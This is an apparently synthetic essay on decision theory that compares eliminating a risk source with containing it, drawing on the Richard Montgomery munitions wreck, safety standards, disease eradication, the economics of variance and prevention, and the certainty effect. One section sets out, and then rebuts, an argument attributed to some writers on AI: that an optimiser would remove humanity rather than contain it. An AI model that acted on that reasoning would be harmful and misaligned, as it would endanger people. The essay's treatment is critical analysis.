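# Removing a Source of Risk or Containing It: Decision Theory When the Chance of Failure Is Not Zero

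## Removing a danger or keeping it under watch

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. One practical problem it addresses is what to do about something that could cause great harm. Whoever is responsible for it can remove it permanently, usually at a high one-time cost, or guard it at a lower running cost and accept a small chance that the guarding fails. Bomb-disposal officers, plant designers, health ministries and states with dangerous rivals all face this choice.

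The British government has faced the choice between removing a danger and watching it in the Thames estuary since 1944. That August, the SS *Richard Montgomery*, an American cargo ship loaded with munitions, ran onto a sandbank about a mile and a half from the town of Sheerness. Crews lifted 2,954 tons of its 6,127-ton cargo before worsening weather and the sinking hull stopped them, according to the official survey report *SS Richard Montgomery* (2025). About 1,400 tons of explosives remain in the forward holds. Nobody may enter the water around the wreck without written permission from the Secretary of State for Transport. The local vessel traffic service watches the wreck day and night, and surveyors regularly scan it with sonar.

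In a study for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Biers (2015), in *Final report on research carried out during FY 14/15*, compared doing nothing, removing the munitions from the wreck of the SS Richard Montgomery, and containing them. The laboratory drew up fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one, to work out the chance of a mass explosion under each option now, in 10 years and in 30. It had almost no data for them, because nobody had recovered a munition from the wreck and researchers knew very little about how decades in sea water affect a bomb. A parliamentary question in 2022 was whether complete removal was necessary and whether it was feasible. The reply, which Parallel Parliament's *SS Richard Montgomery* (2022) reproduces, listed the surveillance, the surveys and a plan to take off the masts, but did not say whether removal was necessary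 or feasible.

Salvors have now removed the wreck's masts, because their weight was straining the old deck and one of them might have fallen into a cargo hold. *Salvage Work Begins on WWII ‘Time Bomb’ Wreck in Thames Estuary* (Schuler, 2026) described the work as a £9.5 million project, and CBS News' *Engineers perform delicate operation on explosives-packed World War II shipwreck* (2026) announced its completion on 23 October. The explosives stayed where they were, and *UK Finally Removes Masts From Sunken WWII Bomb Ship* (Lee, 2026) puts their number at about 13,700 devices. According to The Maritime Executive's *UK Appoints Salvage Company to Remove Masts from Famous WWII Wreck* (2026), the hull is too decayed for anyone to consider removing more of it. JPI Oceans, a European marine research initiative, includes leaving munitions on the seabed among the standard options, on the grounds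 that undisturbed ones sometimes pose the lowest risk, provided that somebody keeps checking them.

Newer modelling suggests that an explosion would do much less damage than calculations from the 1970s predicted. Those calculations had a plume of water rising 3,000 metres and a wave running up to London, and press reports still mention the wave. Hansard's *SS Richard Montgomery* (2026) records a Commons debate in April 2026 in which a transport minister described the newer modelling, which experts at the Ministry of Defence had reviewed. In its worst case, some single-glazed windows might break onshore, no debris would reach a town, and the waves would be unlikely to get past the flood defences. The government was reviewing its own figures, but they are preferable to the old ones because they rest on much better simulation. Some danger remains, since a shipping channel runs close to the wreck,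 and ministers have restricted flying above it.

### The one-year rule

The explosives in the wreck are the *risk source*, meaning the thing, process or agent that could cause the loss. *Elimination* means removing the risk source, at a one-off cost K, so that it can cause no further loss if the removal works. *Containment* means leaving the source in existence and limiting it by monitoring and response, at a yearly cost m. The *residual failure probability*, p, is the chance that the loss occurs despite containment in one year, unless the text gives another period. The *loss*, L, is the size of the harm if that happens.

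Some real cases have features of both removal and containment. The mast project was a large one-time payment, like K, but it counts as containment because it left the source in place and lowered p.

Suppose now that only the coming year matters. Elimination costs K, whatever happens. Containment costs m if all goes well, which has probability 1 − p, and m + L if it fails, which has probability p. Weighting each result by its probability gives an average of

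(1 − p) × m + p × (m + L) = m + pL.

The term pL is the *expected loss*: what failures would cost per year, on average, over a great many identical cases. Comparing the two averages gives the one-year rule:

eliminate if K < m + pL.

As a running example, let K = 100, m = 0.5 a year, p = 0.001 a year and L = 1,000, with K, m and L in, say, millions of pounds. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The expected cost of containment for the year is therefore 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 100 for elimination.

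Elimination is the better choice only if p is above (K − m)/L, which here is 99.5/1,000, or just under one in ten a year. That is about a hundred times the assumed figure. A decision-maker in this position therefore does not need an exact p, only good reason to think that it lies on one side of the threshold. This makes the empty fault trees for the *Richard Montgomery* less of a problem, but the threshold is still no use to someone who cannot say whether the true figure is one in ten or one in a million.

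The monitoring cost is usually the easiest of the four numbers to find. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, valued a contract for surveys of the wreck at £900,000. K is harder to find because nobody knows the full price of a removal until it is finished.

An average doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. The usual measure of this spread is *variance*, the expected squared distance of an outcome from the average. For a loss L with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)L², which in the running example is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000,000 = 999. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 31.6 and is easier to interpret because it is in the same unit as the loss. Containment costs 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation about twenty times as large. This pattern is typical of a rare disaster, since the cost is 0.5 in 999 years out of 1,000 and 1,000.5 in the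 remaining one. Elimination, if it works, costs exactly 100 and has a variance of zero.

Whether the spread should matter depends on what the decision-maker cares about, which decision theorists represent with *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If losing a thousand units is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing one, that option always has the lowest expected cost, and the one-year rule follows. If losing the thousandth unit is worse than losing the first, for example because it bankrupts the firm, the rule understates the case for elimination.

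### How engineers and epidemiologists draw the line

Safety engineers make the same distinction under other names. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers usually try to eliminate the hazard first and, where they cannot, reduce the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. The remaining risk is called *residual risk*, and a risk owner has to decide whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. The paper's example of a hazard that nobody can design out is a radiological spill at a nuclear plant. Running the plant always carries some chance of a spill, so the only way to eliminate the hazard is to do without the plant.

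The system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E, has the same order. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and document risk mitigation measures* quotes its goal, which is always to eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Taken literally, this makes cost relevant only at the second step, which seems to contradict the one-year rule directly. Whether it does depends largely on what "possible" covers. ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* describes the standard as applying from design through to disposal, and at the design stage elimination may cost no more than changing a drawing. K is then tiny and the two approaches agree, but they diverge when the hazard is already built or on the seabed.

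The American standard's probability scale also puts eliminated hazards in a category of their own. An "improbable" event is so unlikely that engineers may assume it will not happen in the life of the item. The level below, "eliminated", is for events that cannot happen. The current version of the standard added this level, according to conference slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Under the one-year rule, by contrast, the step from improbable to eliminated is worth m plus pL, and pL may be close to zero when p is very small.

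The same revision dropped the phrase "residual mishap risk". As the NDIA slides explain, the older concept required somebody to accept the risk at only one point, and it encouraged engineers to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further reductions. This warning applies to containment in general, because a residual risk that someone accepted ten years ago still exists, and someone must still pay m.

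British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means that a risk owner may stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This can require more spending on safety than the one-year rule, under which spending stops as soon as cost exceeds benefit. The two tests give the same result in the running example, because paying 100 to save 1.5 is a ratio of about 67 to one, which is surely grossly disproportionate if only a single year counts. Feakins and colleagues also consider harm that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Its severity seems to be infinite, in which case pL is infinite for any p above zero and no finite K is too much to pay. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but it is hard to see how, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite improvement.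 The running example avoids the problem by keeping L finite.

Epidemiologists draw finer lines, and they use the word "elimination" for something else. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reports the definitions that an expert workshop settled on in 1997:

| Term | Meaning | Where | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease reduced to an acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
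| Elimination of disease | No new cases | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No new infections with the agent | A defined area | Yes, to stop it returning | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | Everywhere | No | None |

A country that has "eliminated" measles goes on vaccinating because the virus can come back from abroad. In the decision theory terms set out above, this is containment, though unusually successful, because the source still exists and the country still pays for vaccination every year. Eradication is the nearest match to elimination in the sense of K, since the spending can then stop. The match is loose, however, because eradication can leave the source of risk in existence. People no longer catch smallpox, the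 list's example of eradication, but the virus survives in guarded laboratory stocks, so the list has no example of extinction.

Specialists have argued over these words too. One group, in a proposal on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication" and to let control measures end once there was no more risk of importing the disease. Others use "elimination" more loosely. In 1997 the World Health Organization named leprosy as a candidate for elimination "as a public health problem", and definitions on the site of the Carter Center, an American health charity, give the threshold as fewer than one case per 10,000 people, which allows some cases to remain. A reader told that a danger has been eliminated may therefore still need to check whether it can do harm and whether control measures are still in place.

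Full eradication of a disease is rare. Dowdle reports that a task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and judged six of them eradicable. *The niche reduction approach* notes that two diseases had been eradicated by 2011, when the United Nations' food agency declared the cattle disease rinderpest gone. Health economists don't automatically aim for eradication either. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, the best strategy is the one with the lowest combined cost of disease and control, which may or may not be elimination.

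### What one year leaves out

This reasoning is the same as the one-year rule's and has the same gaps. The rule treats a sure loss of 1 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, although many people would pay well over 1 to avoid the gamble. It also makes little sense to use a single year to judge a payment that protects every later year, especially when small yearly risks add up. And p may change from year to year. The minister told the Commons that surveys showed no significant worsening of the *Richard Montgomery*, but the 2025 survey had found that the forward section, which holds the explosives, was leaning further each year, and that a stretch of collapsing deck near the bridge had shifted two metres since 2024.

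Removing one source of danger does nothing about others that may threaten the same people. Removal can also go wrong, and it often cannot be undone. Monitoring can miss the change it is meant to detect, in which case the p in the formula is too low. The rule also does not account for a source that reacts to plans to remove it. A rival who learns of such a plan may strike first, whereas bombs corrode at the same rate whether or not anyone plans to lift them.

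## The argument that only removal brings variance to zero

In the running example, containment left a variance of 999 and elimination left none. It is tempting to conclude that a careful enough decision-maker will always eliminate, however small p is and however good the guards are. Some writers on AI have reasoned this way about an AI that could either contain humanity or remove it, but the reasoning is general:

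1. Containment leaves the residual failure probability p above zero.
2. Any p above zero leaves some variance.
3. Only elimination leaves no variance.
4. An optimiser, meaning an agent that always picks the option it ranks highest, prefers less variance.
5. Therefore an optimiser eliminates the risk source.

The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true. Someone can prefer less variance without being willing to pay for it no matter how high the price, and the argument does not include the price, K. The premises also have problems.

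We can reasonably grant that containment leaves p above zero, since no guard is perfect. But removal can also fail. A salvage crew, for example, can set off the bombs it is trying to remove. To consider the argument in its strongest form, we can assume for now that removal always works.

### How variance behaves near zero

The variance formula used in the running example comes from two averages: the yearly loss averages pL, and its square averages pL². Variance equals the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

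variance = pL² − (pL)² = p(1 − p)L².

The monitoring cost m drops out because the decision-maker pays it whatever happens.

This expression is zero both when p = 0 and when p = 1. A bomb that is certain to explode this year has no variance, so zero variance doesn't mean safety. Between those values, the variance rises to a peak of L²/4 at p = 1/2 and then falls. Better guards who cut p from 0.9 to 0.5 would nearly triple the variance, but nobody would reject them for that reason.

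The argument fails because nothing special happens to the variance at p = 0. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, give the slope of the variance as (1 − 2p)L², which is about L² when p is small. With L = 1,000, cutting p from two in a million to one in a million lowers the variance by about 1, and so does cutting it from one in a million to zero.

Suppose an agent minimises its expected loss plus 0.01 times the variance, with p = 0.001 and L = 100. The expected loss is 0.1. The variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000 = 9.99, which adds just under 0.1. Removal is therefore worth about 0.2 to this agent, compared with 0.1 to an agent that ignores variance. If p were one in a million, removal would be worth about 0.0002. Counting variance doubles the value of removal, but that value still shrinks in proportion to p.

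For small p, the general expression is roughly pL × (1 + 0.01L), so disliking variance has the same effect as facing a larger loss. In the running example, where L is 1,000, this multiplies the value of removal by about eleven. Containment for one year then scores 11.5, including the monitoring cost, and elimination still costs 100. Elimination becomes the better choice when p is above about nine in a thousand a year, down from just under one in ten. Someone who dislikes variance this much should remove some sources that the one-year rule would leave in place, but not every source with p above zero.

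The standard deviation comes closer to supporting the argument. It falls only with the square root of p, so cutting p to a hundredth cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. An agent that penalises standard deviation therefore values each unit of reduction in p more as p approaches zero. Suppose the agent adds 0.1 times the standard deviation to its expected loss, with L = 1,000. Removal is then worth about 4.2 when p is one in a thousand and about 0.33 when p is one in 100,000. The second figure is 33 times the expected loss, but it is still small and approaches zero as p does.

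Insurance can also bring the variance to zero without eliminating the source of risk. Suppose that an insurer agrees to pay L in full if containment fails, for a premium of 1.2 a year. Containment then costs 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 a year whatever happens, so its variance is zero, even though p is still 0.001 and the bombs are still there. The decision-maker could also reduce the variance by lowering L, for instance by moving people away. Because the variance depends on the square of L, halving L cuts it by three quarters, whereas halving a small p cuts it by only about half. Insurance does much less for losses that money can't replace, such as the lives of a town's residents, so the claim that only elimination will do is more plausible in those cases.

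### Who prefers less variance?

Whether an optimiser wants less variance depends on what it is optimising. Suppose an agent has a single goal and cares only about the probability of achieving it. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, its expected utility under containment is 1 − p, and once p is known the variance adds no information. This agent prefers a 10 per cent chance of success to a 5 per cent chance, although the better option has nearly twice the variance. Changing the two utilities would not make it risk-averse, because with only two possible outcomes expected utility is always linear in the probability of success. Lowering p from 0.001 to zero is worth as much to it as lowering p from 0.501 to 0.5. Many people feel that the step to certainty should be worth more, but their reason concerns certainty rather than variance.

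An agent with money at stake may well be risk-averse. The usual assumption in economics, as Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, describe it, is that utility rises with wealth but rises more slowly the wealthier the agent is. A curve of this shape is *concave*. When p is small, the most that such an agent will pay to eliminate a source is about

p × [u(w) − u(w − L)] / u′(w),

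where w is its wealth, u(w) is the utility of that wealth, and u′(w) is the utility of one more unit of money. The bracket converts the loss into utility, and the division converts it back into money. Here too the value is proportional to p.

Under logarithmic utility, a common choice, with p = 0.001 and L = 1,000, an agent with a wealth of 2,000 will pay up to about 1.39 to eliminate the risk, compared with an expected loss of 1. An agent with a wealth of 1,001, who would have only 1 left after the loss, will pay up to about 6.9. Even this second agent should refuse to pay 100 to eliminate one year's risk.

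Variance is a poor guide to what these agents want. In 1964 the statistician John Pratt showed that the amount a risk-averse agent will pay beyond the expected loss to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to the variance. A rare catastrophe is not a small risk in Pratt's sense, so his approximation is too low here. It gives 0.25 for the agent with 2,000, when the true figure is 0.39, and 0.5 for the agent with 1,001, when the true figure is 5.9.

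If the loss would take everything, the relevant quantity is what Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz called *fear of ruin*. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, define it as [u(w) − u(0)]/u′(w), the rate at which an agent will pay to reduce its chance of losing all its wealth. With square-root utility this is 2w, so an agent with 1,000 would pay about 2 to escape a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin. With logarithmic utility it is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent would give up nearly everything it owns to escape any chance of ruin, however small. This agent behaves as the argument predicts because its utility of ruin is infinitely negative, which raises the same difficulty as an infinite L. The variance of its wealth is finite and does not explain its behavior.

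Variance matters in its own right only to an agent that follows a *mean-variance* rule, ranking options by their average and variance alone. Harry Markowitz introduced this approach to investment in the 1950s, and it became standard in finance. It can lead to very bad choices when applied to disasters. The table assumes L = 1,000, no monitoring cost, and the agent from the earlier calculation, which minimises expected loss plus 0.01 times the variance.

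| p | Expected loss | Variance | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 999 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 90,000 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under these scores, a certain disaster ranks above containment with any failure probability between 0.1 and 1. This agent would set the bombs off at once rather than hire a guard who succeeds half the time. Yet hiring the guard is plainly better, because it never leads to a worse outcome than a certain explosion and half the time leads to a much better one. Decision theorists say that such an option *dominates* the other, and choosing a dominated option is one of the clearest mistakes in decision theory.

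In 1969, the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made an objection of this kind, which Johnstone and Lindley illustrate with two lottery tickets. Ticket A wins 25 or loses 5, and ticket B wins 45 or loses 5, with equal chances in each case. A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. B is obviously better, but an agent that subtracts 0.025 times the variance from the mean ranks the tickets as equal, and an agent that gives variance more weight picks A.

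Borch concluded that consistent mean-variance preferences were impossible, but Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. They draw on a 1977 reply by the economist David Baron, who pointed out that the mean-variance rule, without further assumptions, implies a quadratic utility function. Quadratic utility rises with wealth up to a peak and then falls, so beyond the peak the agent would prefer less money. If no possible outcome lies beyond the peak, Borch's contradictions disappear. A version of the rule can therefore be consistent when the stakes are limited, but this is of little help in planning for a catastrophe.

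Financial mathematicians have tried to repair the rule. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) replaced it with the closest alternative that never ranks an option below one that it dominates. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) explains that the agent may treat part of its gains as thrown away before calculating the mean and variance. With the guard who succeeds half the time, the agent does best to treat a successful year as if it cost 900. The gap between success and failure is then only 100 and the score is 975, so the agent now prefers the guard to a certain explosion.

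Under the repaired rule, the agent doesn't care whether a successful year costs 0 or 900. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that this is a general weakness of the rule, which can give no value to extra money in some outcomes. Anyone who argues for elimination from a dislike of variance therefore has to choose between the original rule, which sometimes picks the certain disaster, and the repaired one, which sometimes ignores extra money.

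### Why more caution can mean less prevention

The argument may need only the looser idea that cautious people spend more to reduce danger. Economists have studied such spending since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two kinds. *Self-protection* lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does. *Self-insurance* lowers the size of the loss, as a sprinkler system does. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) still uses these categories and groups both under prevention. Monitoring a risk source is mainly self-protection, and eliminating it is self-protection that lowers the probability of loss to zero.

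More risk-averse people buy more self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that they don't necessarily buy more self-protection. A burglar alarm, for example, has to be paid for whether or not burglars come. If they come anyway, the owner loses both the valuables and the price of the alarm, and is worse off than if he had been burgled without an alarm. Self-protection makes the worst outcome less likely but also slightly worse, and a risk-averse person minds the worst outcome most.

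Their example used quadratic utility. *When is safety a normal good?* (Peter, 2022) explains that in this case the more risk-averse of two people chooses more self-protection if the probability of loss is below one half, and less if it is above. This follows from the variance formula, because reducing p lowers the variance when p is below one half and raises it when p is above. Gollier and colleagues observe that nearly every later result in this literature depends on the same threshold.

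Two options with the same mean and variance can still differ in downside risk. Gollier and colleagues discuss an example from a 1970 study by James Mao. Lottery A pays 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. Lottery B pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Going from A to B is like buying self-protection, because the agent pays 1 for certain and the chance of the bad outcome falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Both lotteries have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so a mean-variance agent is indifferent between them. Most of the professional risk managers Mao questioned were averse to downside risk, which favours A because the bad outcome in B pays nothing.

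People who prefer A are what economists call *prudent*. The third derivative of their utility function is positive, which means roughly that they would rather face an extra risk when they are well off than when they are badly off. Prudent people save more when their future income is uncertain, but they may spend less on prevention. In 2005 Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier proved that if a risk-neutral agent would choose a level of self-protection that leaves p at exactly one half, every prudent agent would choose less. Gollier and colleagues compare self-protection to buying a raffle ticket, because both involve a sure payment for better odds, and prudent people are wary of raffles.

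These results weaken the elimination argument less than they seem to, because they matter most when losses are quite likely. When losses are rare, risk-averse agents usually spend more on prevention. Li and Dionne proved that a risk-averse agent whose prudence declines as its wealth grows will spend more on self-protection than a risk-neutral agent, as long as its degree of prudence after the loss is no more than (1 − 2p)/(pL). This limit rises without bound as p approaches zero. In the running example, the limit is about 1. An agent with logarithmic utility that would still have 1,000 after the loss has a prudence of 0.002, which is well below the limit.

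Full elimination also avoids the problem with the burglar alarm, because if the source is certain to be gone, there is no bad outcome for the expense to make worse. Pratt's work implies that a more risk-averse agent will always pay at least as much to eliminate a risk as a less risk-averse one. Gollier and colleagues explain that this need not hold for a partial reduction, for which Stephen Ross found in 1981 that a much stricter condition was necessary. This is probably the best support that economics gives to the idea that removal is special. However, it only supports a claim about who will pay more, and the example of the agent with a wealth of 1,001 showed that the larger payment can be far from 100. The support also disappears if removal can fail, because a failed removal leaves the agent with both the expense and the loss.

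Timing also matters, because a burglar alarm costs money today and prevents a theft in some later year. In 2009, Mario Menegatti put the expense and the possible loss into separate periods and found that prudence encouraged self-protection instead of discouraging it. But people can also prepare for a loss by saving. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) found that once agents could save, the earlier difference between self-insurance and self-protection returned: greater risk aversion always increased self-insurance, but increased self-protection only if the loss was unlikely enough.

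In a recent review, *The Self-Protection Problem*, Peter (2025) writes that clean results have proved "notoriously difficult" to derive even in the simplest model, with one possible loss and one way to prevent it. Evidence about real behaviour is limited and mixed. In a 2021 experiment on unreliable insurance, which has the same mathematical form as self-protection, Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt found that more risk-averse people bought more protection, particularly when the chance of loss was below one half. Mayrhofer and Schmitz studied influenza vaccination and found that it had no link with risk aversion and a weak negative link with prudence.

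### When removal is free

One version of the argument works. Suppose an agent cares only about whether its goal succeeds and loses nothing by removing the source of risk. Its probability of success is 1 − p if it contains the source and 1 if it removes the source, so it will choose removal whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a trillion.

The striking conclusion comes from the assumption that removal is free. Variance doesn't appear in the proof, and the result hardly depends on what the agent cares about, since almost anyone would remove a danger if doing so were free. If K is zero, an agent following the one-year rule also chooses elimination whenever m + pL is above zero, and so does the agent with logarithmic utility.

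For an agent that cares only about success, the harm done by removal is the amount d by which it lowers the chance of success. Removal might use up fuel the agent needed for something else, destroy something useful along with the danger, or go wrong and cause the failure it was meant to prevent. If monitoring takes nothing away from the goal, the agent should remove the source only when d is less than p. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.002, removal would lower the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.998, so containment is better. If monitoring does take resources away from the goal, the resulting drop in the chance of success is added to p, which strengthens the case for removal. But as p and the burden of monitoring shrink, the largest d the agent can accept shrinks with them. Removing every source, however small its risk, is therefore justified only if d = 0.

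Removal can be expensive and still have d = 0. An agent with far more resources than its goal requires could spend 100 million pounds on removal without making success any less likely. But it would still have to be sure that the attempt was safe, and nobody could assume that about the *Richard Montgomery*, where lifting the bombs could set them off.

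## Whether certainty deserves extra weight

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a test of the feeling that eliminating a risk is worth more than reducing a larger risk by the same amount. Someone is forced to play Russian roulette, pulling the trigger of a six-chamber revolver once, but can first pay to remove some of the bullets. In one game the gun holds four bullets and the player can remove one. In the other it holds two and the player can remove both. Nearly everyone would pay more in the two-bullet game, where the purchase makes survival certain. Under standard theory, the player should pay the same amount in both games.

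Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a utility of zero, however much money the player leaves behind. If the chance of survival is s without the purchase and t with it, the highest price x worth paying satisfies

t × u(w − x) = s × u(w), or u(w − x)/u(w) = s/t.

Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, so s/t is 2/3. Removing both of two bullets raises it from 4/6 to 1, so s/t is also 2/3 and x is the same. Removing the only bullet raises it from 5/6 to 1, so s/t is 5/6 and the player should give up a sixth of u(w), compared with a third for one bullet of four. Starting from a full gun, the share of u(w) worth giving up to remove each single bullet is, in turn, the whole, a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and a sixth. The player should therefore pay least to remove the last bullet, even though doing so makes survival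 certain.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call the reason the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone facing four bullets will probably die, so if money is useless to the dead, they lose little by spending it. Participants in *Zeckhauser's roulette*, an online debate about the problem, worked out that the player should pay as much to remove one bullet from a full gun as to remove all six. Death is certain without the purchase in either case, so the player should hand over everything.

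### If the dead have a use for money

Some participants in the debate objected that people care a great deal about their estates. If money is worth as much to the player's heirs as to the player, the price the player should pay depends only on how far the chance of death falls. Removing two bullets is then worth more than removing one, as most people feel, but removing the last bullet is worth exactly as much as removing any other single bullet.

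A bloodless version by Michael Dekker, which the debate also discusses, replaces the gun with a game show. A contestant picks one of six boxes, and each winning box holds a prize of 900. If two boxes are empty, a contestant who values money in proportion to its amount would pay up to 300 of the prize to have both filled. If four are empty, the same contestant would also pay up to 300 to have one filled, provided that only winners pay. If the contestant has to pay in advance, win or lose, the limit is still 300 in the first case but falls to 150 in the second.

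Removing a risk is usually like paying in advance. The British government would still have a use for £100 million after an explosion in the Thames estuary, so the dead-anyway effect hardly applies. When the loss would destroy the decision-maker, the effect does apply, and it makes reducing the risk to zero worth less than earlier reductions of the same size. In one of Pratt and Zeckhauser's examples, money keeps some of its value after death, and a person with a wealth of 50 will pay 15.7 to cut the risk of death from 25 per cent to 18.75 per cent. By the same formula, a cut from 6.25 per cent to zero is worth 13.7.

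The order can also reverse. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention earners whose families would need money more if the earner died. Spending hurts them most when death is likely, so they should pay most to remove the last bullet. The extra payment reflects the family's needs rather than any weight on certainty itself. For public spending, Pratt and Zeckhauser would remove the dead-anyway effect, because the money comes from everyone and not only from people who may soon die.

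One participant in the debate defended the common intuition by appealing to blame. A player who refuses to pay in the two-bullet game and then dies will look like a miser who could have bought complete safety. With four bullets, the same player would look like a victim whether or not they had paid. Officials who monitor a danger instead of removing it face similar blame if it causes a disaster. This may give them good personal reasons to prefer removal, but it doesn't make removal better for the public.

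### What people pay for zero

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the preference for sure outcomes the *certainty effect* in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. In one question, 80 per cent of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, and 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this reversal, because dividing both chances by four makes the better option's advantage smaller but leaves it the better option. Certainty may not be the whole explanation, because the sure option was also the only one that could not leave people with nothing.

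Their question about insurance is closer to the choice between removal and containment. They asked students to imagine being undecided about insuring some property at the going premium, then offered a "probabilistic" policy at half the premium. If a loss occurred on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and receive full compensation. On an even day, the insurer would refund the premium and the customer would bear the loss. Eighty per cent of the students turned the policy down.

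A risk-averse person who is undecided about full cover should prefer a policy that provides half the protection for half the premium, because under concave utility the first half of a payment reduces utility less than the second. In 1997 Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky found that people wanted more than 20 per cent off the premium to accept a 1 per cent chance that the insurer would not pay, although a discount of about 1 per cent would cover the expected loss. People who feel this way about insurance will probably also want a lot in return for accepting containment instead of removal.

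The 1979 results have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated most of the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between questions came out as before, although the effects were usually smaller.

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) provides the most detailed evidence for health risks. Interviewers showed about 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, a fictitious insecticide priced at $10 or a toilet cleaner priced at $2. They said the product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles, and asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions. The table gives the average extra payment per bottle for each successive cut in both rates.

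| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

Standard theory predicts that each cut in risk will be worth a little less than the one before. The second cut fits that prediction, but the price jumps for the last cut, which brings the risk to zero. In every group, at least 59 per cent of shoppers valued the last cut above the middle one, and at most 11 per cent did the reverse. The questions were hypothetical, so the dollar amounts may be unreliable, but the same people answered all of them and the pattern is clear.

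The shoppers also offered extra to eliminate one kind of poisoning when the other kind remained. Those without young children would pay $2.05 to remove all the inhalation poisonings from the insecticide while the skin poisonings stayed at 15 per 10,000, and $1.85 for the reverse. They would pay only $1.37 to remove ten of each. They therefore offered more for a bottle with 15 injuries per 10,000 than for one with ten. They did so whichever kind was eliminated, so the reason cannot be that they thought one injury was much worse than the other.

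*Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) found a weaker preference for reducing risk to zero in a postal survey of judges, legislators, company heads, economists, environmentalists and waste-policy experts. Respondents considered two cities where leaking landfills caused cancer, with eight cases a year in the larger city and four in the smaller. The first option halved the cases in both cities. The second cut them from eight to three in the larger city and from four to three in the smaller. The third eliminated all four cases in the smaller city and prevented some in the larger one.

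When all three options prevented six cases, 18 per cent of respondents ranked the complete cleanup first. Baron and colleagues count this as a bias towards zero risk, but ranking the options at random would have put it first a third of the time. The version in which the complete cleanup prevented only five cases is stronger evidence, because 42 per cent still failed to rank it last and 11 per cent ranked it first. Economists and waste experts made this mistake least often. Concern for fairness may have hidden some of the attraction of zero risk, because both cities started with four cases per million people and only the option that halved both rates kept them equal.

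### Error or taste

Viscusi and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might pay extra to reduce a risk to zero. One is that a remaining risk causes worry and takes effort to think about. These are real burdens of containment, and a decision-maker can include them in its running cost, m. Another is that people overestimate small probabilities. Someone who believes that a risk of five in 10,000 is 20 in 10,000 will pay too much to remove it, and better information should correct the mistake. The third comes from prospect theory, which replaces probabilities with *decision weights*. Small probabilities get more weight than their size warrants, but zero gets none, so removing a small risk looks like a larger reduction than it is.

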